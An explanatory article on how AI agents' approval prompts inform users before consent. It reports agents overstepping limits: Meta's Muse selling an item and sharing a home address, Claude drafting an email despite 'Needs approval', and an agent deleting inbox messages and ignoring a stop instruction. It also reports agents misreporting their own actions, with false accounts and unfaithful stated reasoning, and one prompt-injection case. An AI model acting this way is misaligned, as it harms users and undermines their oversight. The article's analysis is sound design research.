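# Explaining an AI agent's effects to users in human terms before they grant consent

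## What an agent asks a user to agree to

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf. It can search a mailbox, send a file, change who can open a document, or delete things. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, a message that describes the proposed action and asks the user to allow or deny it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this prompt the main point at which human judgment enters an agent's work.

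Informed consent requires a competent person to agree freely, after receiving and understanding information about what they are agreeing to. Medical law and European data protection law each turn this into their own list of requirements. A user can click "Allow" without giving informed consent. With agents, most of the difficulty is in informing the user. The user has to learn from a short message what the software is about to do, and the message has to be accurate. The software's actions sometimes affect people the message doesn't mention.

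### From a request to a prompt

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and cannot delete anything on its own. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine such a model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user's request becomes an action. The harness, a program that surrounds the model, passes the request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, an exact technical instruction with its arguments, such as a command to delete a particular file. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. If the user allows the call, the harness runs it and returns the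 result to the model, which can then issue another call. One session may go through hundreds of these rounds.

The user makes a request once and then approves steps that the model has chosen. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, states that the model selects tools based on its reading of the context and the user's words. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it leaves the design to the applications.

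Agents vary widely in what they ask users to approve. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses for coding agents and found that three let the built-in file tools change any file in the user's project without asking, while the other three asked first. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, frequent prompts or automatic review by another model, with little transparency or user control. They found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

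### The shared folder

In a hypothetical case, a user is running out of cloud storage and asks her agent to get her more. The agent finds a large shared folder in her account and proposes to delete it. The folder holds 412 photos, and deleting it would also remove them for the three other people who use it. The storage service would keep the folder recoverable for 30 days.

Four separate things are in play here, and a prompt can easily run them together:

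- **The tool call** is the instruction that the harness will execute, here a deletion aimed at one folder.
- **The effects** are what changes in the world if the call runs: 412 photos disappear for four people, and a 30-day period begins in which someone can still bring them back.
- **The reason** is the agent's case for acting. The folder takes up a lot of space, and the user asked for space.
- **The permission requested** may cover this one deletion, or every deletion from now on.

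The permission is easy to overlook because it is often in the wording of a button. Michael and Roesner found permission systems that offer "Always", "Once" and "Never", choices familiar from mobile phones. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. One of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The program `sed -i` edits files in place, so a user who picks that answer to get one word changed also lets the agent make later edits of the same kind without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products and proposals that ask the user to decide on a whole plan, a set of file changes, or a wider scope of access, and some that let the user edit the action before approving it.

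A refusal can be just as ambiguous. If the user in the example answers "no", she may want to keep this folder, object to the agent making room by deleting things other people use, or want it to buy a larger plan instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems separate the rejection of one action from the rejection of an approach, and distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. An agent with permission to delete files can delete more than the user asked it to without exceeding that permission.

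The agent's reason helps with that judgment. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. But a reason is poor evidence about effects. An agent can give a sensible reason, such as "This folder is large and you need space," without revealing that three other people would lose their photos. An agent's account can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. Among those that recorded how the agent reacted to harm it had caused, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Because the collection covers only cases of misuse, it does not show how often agents misreport in ordinary use. It does support Hossain and colleagues' decision to take the description of the pending action from a trusted record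 of the call instead of the agent's paraphrase.

### The raw call and the vague description

A harness could show the user the tool call itself. In the example it might look like this:

```
DELETE /files/1xQ7bV9kTz0
```

Or it could show a short description, "Clean up files". Neither gives the user much to decide on.

| What the user would need to know | Raw call | "Clean up files" |
|---|---|---|
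| What kind of action it is | Deletion | Unclear; could mean sorting or renaming |
| What it acts on | An identifier with no name | "Files" |
| How much disappears | Missing | Missing |
| Who else loses access | Missing | Missing |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Missing | Missing |
| Why the agent proposes it | Missing | A hint of tidying, no mention of storage |
| Whether the "yes" covers later deletions | Missing | Missing |

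The raw call is exact but omits most of what matters to the user. It is modeled on a real call for Google Drive, which consists of the word DELETE and an address ending in a file's identifier. Google's documentation says the call permanently removes the file without moving it to the trash, and if the target is a folder, also deletes everything inside that the user owns. A user couldn't learn this from the call itself. Google also documents a separate operation that moves a file to the trash, from which the owner can restore it within 30 days, but in everyday English both operations are called "deleting".

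The right answer for the user in the example depends on the service. According to Google's help pages, when the owner of a Drive file puts it in the trash, other people can keep using it until Drive permanently deletes it. Items in the trash also still take up storage, so moving the folder there would not free the space she asked for until someone emptied the trash or the 30 days ran out. Dropbox keeps deleted files for 30 days, or longer on some plans, and lets only people with edit access restore a shared file. Besides translating the call into English, an accurate explanation must therefore account for the service's rules and the folder's current state, including who shares it.

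"Clean up files" is the opposite. Every user understands the words, and they suggest that the files are clutter. In a blog post on tools' self-descriptions, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent selects a deletion tool, and the application lists the files to be deleted. Such a list would be a clear improvement, but 412 file names would still leave out the three other people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern when an action affects bystanders who never dealt with the agent. The user cannot consent for them, but she can take them into account if the prompt mentions them.

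### Two ways for an explanation to fail

An explanation of consequences can be true but mean nothing to the person who reads it, and even a clear explanation can be false or incomplete.

Uninformative approval prompts, which show commands but not their effects on files, contributed to 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. The Codex prompt for replacing one word was accurate, but few people could have read it. It showed a one-line command-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and then searched the result, when the only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one file. Short commands can be uninformative too. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

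An explanation can be clear but false if it relies on a supplier's description of its own tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a supplier can label a tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol's maintainers warn that a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so applications must treat these labels as untrusted hints unless they come from a trusted source. As of March 2026, no application displayed the labels in its approval prompts. An application that did could tell users that a tool "only reads your files" when the tool also deletes them.

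Omission is harder to spot, since every word in the prompt may be correct. Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The prompt omits where the file's contents came from, which is the one fact that would change the user's answer.

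Plainer wording tends to drop facts, and restoring them gives the user more to read. The extra reading can be worthwhile. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a short description of an action scored 57.1% on comprehension, while those who also saw the exact arguments of the call scored 67.9%. The second group's median decision time was longer, at 23.4 seconds compared with 16.3. These figures are only a rough guide, because each group had 20 unpaid volunteers and the analysis was not preregistered.

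### Comprehension and the feeling of being informed

For consent, comprehension means what a person can correctly say about an action after reading the explanation. In the shared folder example, one would ask the user who will lose the photos and what the deadline is for recovering them. Asking whether she feels well informed would not measure her comprehension.

Psychologists have long documented the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises Rozenblit and Keil's work on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they know how a bicycle or a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt that they understood the system, but then predicted its decisions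 in new cases poorly. A review of earlier research in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) similarly reports that people can misinterpret even explanations that are very easy to understand, and that simplified explanations can lead people to overestimate what they know.

This limits what studies that rely on ratings can show. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 participants looked at charts about an AI model's behaviour, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Because both outcomes are perceptions, participants may have understood more or only felt surer.

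Users of agents may also overestimate how well they understand them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of practitioners said that they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but the researchers caution that people typically understand less than they report. Almost half of the people they interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. The participants were software professionals, and there is little reason to expect someone who uses an agent to manage family photos to judge their own understanding better.

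### What design guidance asks for

Microsoft has published advice on wording such messages in *Pattern 16A*, "feedforward", which means conveying the consequences of an action before the user takes it. Microsoft recommends it when the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo. It advises designers to describe consequences as specifically as possible, in words or through a preview, and to make clear whether they affect one user or everyone on the system. Severe consequences justify a dialog that halts everything, while a less prominent indicator is enough for minor ones. Microsoft wrote the pattern for cases where a user's own action, such as giving feedback, changes how an AI system behaves later. The advice on scope still applies to the shared folder, because it would make the designer ask who else the deletion affects.

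Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), from Amazon Web Services, covers AI that creates, edits or deletes things in a user's account. It calls these changes "mutating actions" and matches the level of authorization to the risk, with simple approval for adding a tag and an additional confirmation for a permanent deletion. Before the user decides, the dialog should state the proposed change, its good and bad consequences, the affected resources, and whether it can be reversed. The button should name the action, such as "Delete" rather than "OK".

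This guidance would fill most of the gaps in the table above if applied to the folder of photos, but parts of it fit less well. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, designers list resources by unique identifier, which is useful to an engineer who manages servers but would mean nothing to the owner of the photos. The checklist covers affected resources but not affected people. The sample message for the start of a deletion explains that the objects in a storage container must be deleted before the container, but it doesn't include the number of objects or whether the loss is permanent.

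Neither company reports testing its pattern with users. The advice is sensible, and much of it follows from what the bad prompts lack, but that does not show that it works. To find out, someone would have to show ordinary users a prompt built this way and then ask them what happens to the other three people's photos.

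## A coding agent explains its own command

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Its developer, Anthropic, documents the approval prompt in enough detail to examine it line by line. The prompt shows the proposed command below a one-line English description written by the model. Users who aren't programmers have to rely on that description because they can't read the command.

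### What the prompt contains

Anthropic's example is a request to run a project's tests. The heading is "Bash command", after Bash, a program that carries out typed instructions. Below it the user sees a description, "Run the test suite", then the literal command, `npm test`, and the sentence "This command requires approval". Claude Code then asks whether to proceed and offers four answers:

- Yes
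- Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *`
- Yes, and switch to auto mode
- No

"Yes" approves this command once. The second answer also saves a rule that applies in every later session in the same repository (the folder that holds the project and its history). The asterisk in the rule stands for any further text, so the rule allows `npm test` followed by anything. The third answer approves the command and turns on auto mode, in which a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews later actions in the user's place.

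Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show the user everything that answer would allow. Otherwise the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand in the settings. This is a sensible condition for consent, because the user then permits only what the prompt showed. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) applied the same idea to the list of recently blocked actions, where a user can no longer approve a call they can't read in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

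But "everything it would allow" refers to commands, and `npm test`, like `python3 setup.py`, runs whatever is in a script. For `npm test`, that is the script the project has stored under the name "test". If someone, including the agent, later changes that script, the saved rule will still allow `npm test`, even though the command now does something different.

The user can also attach a comment to a "Yes" or a "No". After a "No", Claude receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. After a "Yes", Claude Code runs the action before passing on the comment, so someone who adds "but make a backup first" has approved the action without the backup. It is safer to set a condition by answering "No" and putting the condition in the comment. In the main conversation, a "No" without a comment stops Claude's turn.

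Claude Code has sometimes recorded consent that the user did not give, a fault that a well-written explanation would not have prevented. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists another case, which Anthropic fixed on 1 September 2026. When a user rejected the consent prompt for Remote Control, a feature for continuing a session from another device, Claude Code treated the rejection as consent and connected on the next request without asking.

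Many users will now see these prompts less often. From version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless a setting changes this. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text Claude has read. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

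### One deletion, line by line

Suppose that someone who doesn't program asks Claude Code to tidy a folder of work documents. It proposes `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, a command that Anthropic uses as an example in its documentation. With an invented but typical description, the prompt might look like this:

```
Bash command

  Remove temporary files
  find . -name '*.tmp' -delete

This command requires approval
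Do you want to proceed?

  Yes
  Yes, and switch to auto mode
  No
```

| Line | What a non-programmer learns | What she would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Bash command" | The agent wants to run something | What such a command can reach |
| "Remove temporary files" | Some files will go, and they sound unimportant | Which files, how many, and whether anyone needs them |
| `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` | The word "delete" | That it covers every subfolder and bypasses the trash |
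| "This command requires approval" | Claude Code has stopped to ask | How serious it is, since the same line appears above a routine test |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Fewer interruptions | That a model will review most later actions in her place |

`find .` searches the current folder and every folder inside it. The middle part of the command selects names that end in `.tmp`, and `-delete` removes each match. The command doesn't check whether a file is temporary, so the description is a claim about the files' contents based only on their names. Files with such names usually are temporary, but a word processor may have saved a draft under one before it crashed, and the command would delete that draft too.

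Claude Code treats `find` as a read-only program and normally runs it without asking, but in Manual mode it asks when the command includes an action such as `-delete`. Without `-delete`, its last word, this command would only list the matching files, which makes for an easy trial run. A programmer spots the difference at once, but someone who takes `find` to mean searching can learn why the command needs permission only from the description.

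Whether an action triggers a prompt is also a poor guide to how much damage it could do. In the mode that accepts file edits automatically, Anthropic lets `rm`, the ordinary command for deleting files, run without a prompt on most paths inside the working folder. The `find` command, by contrast, is hard to pre-approve. Claude Code treats the asterisk in a saved rule as a wildcard, so it would keep prompting the user for this command. These distinctions make sense for security, but the user can't infer from them which deletions matter.

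The prompt also omits whether the user can undo the deletion. Claude Code's rewind feature would not bring back most of the `.tmp` files in this folder, though a user who knows about the feature might reasonably expect it to. Rewind restores earlier versions of files, but as Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it does not track files that only shell commands have changed. It can restore a file only if Claude's own editing tools have previously touched it.

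Soldani suggests that users ask five questions before approving anything they didn't write: exactly which files, account or host the action touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether it is reversible, whether it could expose a password or key, and whether a read-only action could provide the same information first. These are good questions, but for the `find` command, users have to look at the disk to answer the first and know the shell to answer the next two, so the checklist works best for people who already know almost enough to judge the command without it.

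Anthropic has written better prompts for actions with a narrower range of effects. In September 2026, it changed the terminal prompt for editing the data behind an artifact, a page Claude publishes that other people may be able to open. The prompt is now a card that shows how many documents are involved and who can open the page. The owner of the shared photo folder needed the same two kinds of fact, a quantity and the other people affected. That month, Anthropic also reworded the option that covers the `.claude` settings folder to describe what it actually allows.

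A shell command is harder to describe this way. The software that handles an artifact edit deals with one kind of change and can count the documents, while a shell command can do nearly anything the user's account can do, and its effects depend on the state of the computer when it runs. Something has to count the files before the screen can show "this will delete 38 files".

### Explanation on request

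Claude Code users could once press Ctrl+E on a Bash or PowerShell prompt (PowerShell is a similar program from Microsoft) to see an explanation of the command. Anthropic's page on keyboard shortcuts confirms that a model generated the explanation and that the feature existed only before version 2.1.257. Anthropic's changelog records the removal on 1 September 2026 and gives no reason. Ishikawa lists the removal among that release's breaking changes.

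Soldani's handbook still says that the key works and that it explains a command's risk without running the command. The first edition was checked against a version from August 2026, when the feature existed. The second edition, from November, claims a full check against Anthropic's documentation, but that check seems to have missed this passage. Anthropic's own pages are better evidence of the feature's current status, and according to them the key no longer explains anything.

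Some evidence suggests that users want such a feature. In *Cursor*, a code editor with a built-in agent, the approval card lets users run a command once, always allow it or skip it. In a post on Cursor's forum titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, one user described having to stop, look up each part of a chained command elsewhere and guess whether the full command did what they intended. They asked for a breakdown of each program in the chain, its arguments, the order of the steps, the agent's purpose and the expected outcome, including what might go wrong.

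The reply acknowledged that Cursor's card showed why the agent had paused, but not what the command would do. It gave no date for a change and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat in the meantime. One thread can't show how many users want this explanation, but the request came from someone who uses a coding agent and still finds its commands hard to understand.

The five requested items require different information. A model can work out the programs, arguments and order from the command alone, and will probably do this well for common tools. It needs the conversation to explain the agent's purpose, and information about the computer to predict the outcome. Given only the text of `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, a model can explain that the command deletes every matching file below the current folder, which is much better than "Remove temporary files". It can't tell that there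 are 38 of them or that one is an unsaved draft. In a separate chat, the model also lacks the conversation that led to the command, so the user would have to supply the agent's purpose.

In Claude Code, a user can still get an explanation by answering "No" and typing a question as the comment, such as "Which files would this delete?" Claude receives the question as the reason for the refusal and continues from there. This is clumsier than pressing a key, because the user has to refuse an action they may want, but it lets Claude inspect the folder before answering.

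### What developers tell their models

The quality of the description in a prompt depends on the model that writes it, and developers give their models written rules on the subject. In September 2025, OpenAI added provisions on agents to its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under these provisions, a model should act within a scope agreed with the user, including which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects the user accepts and when it must stop and ask. It should also keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse, and tell the user about them.

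Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. It says Claude should neither lie nor create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also says that pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

If Claude had looked in the folder and seen that some of the files held drafts, describing the command as "Remove temporary files" would breach Anthropic's standard of honesty, and OpenAI's rules would require an agent to mention the loss. Without looking, Claude could give the same description as an honest guess and leave the user no better informed, because a rule against misleading people does not by itself require an agent to find out what it doesn't know.

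Instructions of this kind also influence what a model tries to do, but they don't guarantee it. Anthropic says this about permissions, where instructions to Claude shape what it attempts but Claude Code enforces the permission rules. Those rules match the text of a command and do not check whether the agent's explanation above it is true.

### Reasons and effects

A user, or a program acting for them, can check a stated effect, such as "this deletes 38 files in four folders", against the disk. A reason, such as "these files are left over from an old build", is partly a claim about what went on inside the model, and the user usually has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

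Experiments give grounds for caution about the reasons a model states. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of candor.

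*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap by a different method. The researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

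These results come from older models on short, artificial tasks, so the percentages should not be applied to a current coding agent explaining a deletion. But a current agent could still give an inaccurate explanation of a correct result. In the addition example, checking the result would not have exposed the problem. Finding it required access to the model's internals, which users do not have.

The person deciding about the `.tmp` files mainly needs to know what the command will delete, not which internal pathway led Claude to propose it. She can check whether it will delete 38 files by listing the matching files just before the deletion. Claude's reason matters to her only for judging whether the deletion fits what she asked for, and she can largely judge that by comparing the command's effect with her request.

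Statements of effect can also be wrong, but the errors are easier to catch. While preparing his handbook, Soldani used automated summaries of Anthropic's documentation, and one pass wrongly listed three real features as non-existent. He found the mistakes because he could compare the summary with the page. Since an agent's closing statement is not evidence, he similarly advises users to ask which files the agent changed and which checks ran, and then to inspect the files.

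Software can help with the comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic made the result of a Bash command include a record of the files the command had changed, in setups where Claude edits files through Bash. The record comes after the action, too late for consent, but it doesn't depend on the agent's memory of what it did. Building a consent prompt from recorded events applies the same idea before the user answers.

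Some effects are hard to recognise even when the user can see the whole command. For example, an agent can put the content of a private document into the address of a link to a public website that draws diagrams. Opening the link sends that content to the website, though the user might think it only displays a picture. Since September 2026, Anthropic's auto mode has treated such links as uploads. If an agent described the action as "Open a diagram", the description would be true and plausible, but it would not tell the user that the document's content was leaving the computer.

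### How programmers answer

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is hard to interpret on its own, because most of what a coding agent proposes may well deserve approval, in which case a careful reader would approve most of it too. To tell whether users approve carefully or out of habit, we would need to know how often they approve requests they should refuse.

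Their own study offers some help, since it asked programmers what they do when a prompt appears. The questions on permissions went to 107 of the survey's participants:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Checking the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Looking mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
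| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These habits overlap, and people tend to describe their own more favourably than an observer would. The same survey shows signs of this, as 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions when asked about attention in general, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. The true level of scrutiny is probably lower than either figure.

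A quarter of the respondents looked mainly at the command or the title. Someone who reads only the title in the example above would decide based on "Remove temporary files", so a reassuring description does the most harm to the people who read least. A designer who expects people to skim would say in the title how many files will be removed and that this can't be undone.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. For deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to grant permission, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive while working in a confined environment. This interviewee keeps backups and, when an agent asks to delete something, asks it why. If the answer holds up, they prefer to delete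 it themselves.

That is a good defence, but it depends on the user recognising a deletion. A programmer slows down on seeing `-delete`, but the owner of the work documents might not, particularly if the description had read "Tidy up build leftovers" and the only English word showing that files would be deleted came at the end of a line of code.

Frequent permission requests wear down even people who know what to look for. One interviewee had worried about permissions "quite a bit" at first, but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another found reading and approving each one exhausting. A third said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. A fourth said that under a three-hour deadline they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or time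 pressure, and that software should not treat it as evidence of what the user wants in future.

Of the full sample of 115 programmers, 62.6% also had doubts about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something without showing the changes. To check agents' work, 73.9% reviewed the changes by hand, 67.0% looked at logs or the agent's written reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. These checks happen mostly during or after the work, so they can catch a bad edit while an earlier version still exists, but they come too late to save a file that is already gone.

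Of the respondents, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's written reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. This may do little harm if they spend the time reviewing the agent's changes instead, because such reasoning can correspond only loosely to what a model does.

One interviewee, who was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as agents are meant to do, but the interviewee could not tell whether that alternative respected their refusals. To be useful, an explanation of the agent's next step would have had to mention those refusals.

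Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that can't. For the `find` command, the prompt would add the line "These files will not go to the trash, and rewind cannot restore them." The line is short enough for someone who skims, and a non-programmer would understand it. Nobody in the study saw such a prompt, so we don't know whether it would change participants' answers.

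## Standing permissions for everyday tasks

A standing permission is a rule that a user sets in advance to allow a class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. It spares the user the kind of repeated prompts that wore down the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' study, but it can also mean agreeing to actions that nobody can yet describe in detail.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, learned how much one such permission covered. He had let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup before Robb knew about any of it.

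### The keyboard sale

Robb described the incident in a post on 27 September, which SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reproduces. He wrote that Muse had "told people my address and agreed a lowball price". Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* describes his screenshots, which show a Logitech keyboard listed at $15 and a buyer who planned to come between 8 and 10 p.m. The buyer arrived at about 9:15. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, while Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

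Mint, an Indian news outlet, reports that the accepted offer was $600. That figure is probably wrong, because the listing price was $15, Robb called the accepted price low, and Mint also mentions an error in how the price was displayed.

At first, Robb said he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. After reviewing the records with Meta's team, he added that he had allowed Muse during setup to message Marketplace buyers automatically, SMARTmania reports. Muse had offered him a one-time or a lasting permission, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting any particular offer.

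Meta replied that its review had found no breach of the privacy controls. Mint reports that Meta also promised to make the permission prompt clearer, though SMARTmania attributes that promise to Robb's account of what Meta told him.

Meta and Robb can both be right. "Always" specifies how long a permission lasts but not what the messages may do. One message can confirm that the keyboard is still for sale, another can reveal where the seller lives, and another can commit him to a price. The software treats all three as the same action, sending a message. Robb thought he had handed over the correspondence but kept the decision to sell.

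The false "Yep I'm here!" is a separate fault, because permission to send messages does not justify sending false ones. It also misled the buyer, who had agreed to nothing, had driven 30 minutes, and could not reliably tell which messages came from a person. Robb later suggested that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse".

Afterwards, Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. The limit is sensible, but he only typed it into the chat, and a model may not follow such an instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

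### Scope and duration

Meta explains in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) that users must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can choose whether Muse may act without asking and how long that permission lasts. Meta adds that each yes covers only what the user approved. This would not have settled Robb's case, because he and Meta understood his yes differently. The rule on purchases would not have protected him either, since he was selling.

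Meta also describes a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Such a check can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but it can't help a user who has granted more than he realised.

The general settings raise a similar problem. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), a how-to guide from a small website, describes how they looked in October. For connected apps, a user can choose "Always ask" or the less strict "Ask for some actions", which is the default. Under the default, Muse asks before actions that "may share your information or make important changes". Most people would expect this to cover giving a stranger their home address, but someone who has also pressed "Allow Always" for messages can't tell from the labels which setting applies to a message containing that address.

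Users can also lose track of permissions. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts by Meta staff. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall being asked for access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had access to notifications on Android phones by default. These are employees' reports, not the findings of an investigation. If the colleague was right, the permission was active without any prompt.

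Meta lets users change or remove access whenever they want, which European data protection law also protects. Removing access stops later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, interviewed in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), gives the example of a credit card. An agent with access to it can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. Even if Robb had withdrawn his permission as soon as he heard about the sale, the buyer would still have had his address.

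### The choice inherited from phones

These permission choices come from mobile phones, where the results were already discouraging. A 2012 study by Felt and colleagues examined how well Android users notice and understand permissions. Yan cites it as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand what they are granting. Michael and Roesner, citing other research that predates today's agents, warn that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

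The history of phone permissions concerns an easier problem. A phone permission typically covers one resource, such as the camera or the user's location, and the app's developer has already decided what the app will do with it. An agent decides what to do during the task, so "Always" can cover actions that neither the user nor the developer had in mind. This is how Robb's permission to send messages became a permission to sell.

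### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner tested five agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for desktop work), Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The agents' settings mostly left users with either frequent prompts or automatic review that they could barely inspect.

ChatGPT's chat and agent modes were at opposite extremes. Chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

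The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's technical log, the software had marked the tool call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had picked a setting whose name implies that Claude will ask first, and could rule out this kind of silent approval only by blocking the tool altogether.

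Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and regained it when the user reopened them. To end the access permanently, the user had to revoke it through the operating system, if that was possible, or uninstall the app. Codex was clearer about its automatic review, which was off by default and which the user could turn off again at any time. But the review covered every tool in a session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while personally approving emails.

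These findings date from one period, and the products change quickly. The researchers could see only how the agents behaved, not their code. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of the others learned new rules from a user's answers and gave no way to prevent or undo this, which assumes that one answer holds for every future case.

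### An experiment with three designs

Yan tested whether people do better when they write the rules themselves. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and calendar tasks, then a trip to the airport, then tidying up after the trip. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

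Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A model compared each action with the task, let 8 run and referred 10 to the participant.
- **User-written rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

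All three designs described the actions in the same plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The tools' technical names appeared only if the participant opened an extra panel.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
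| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

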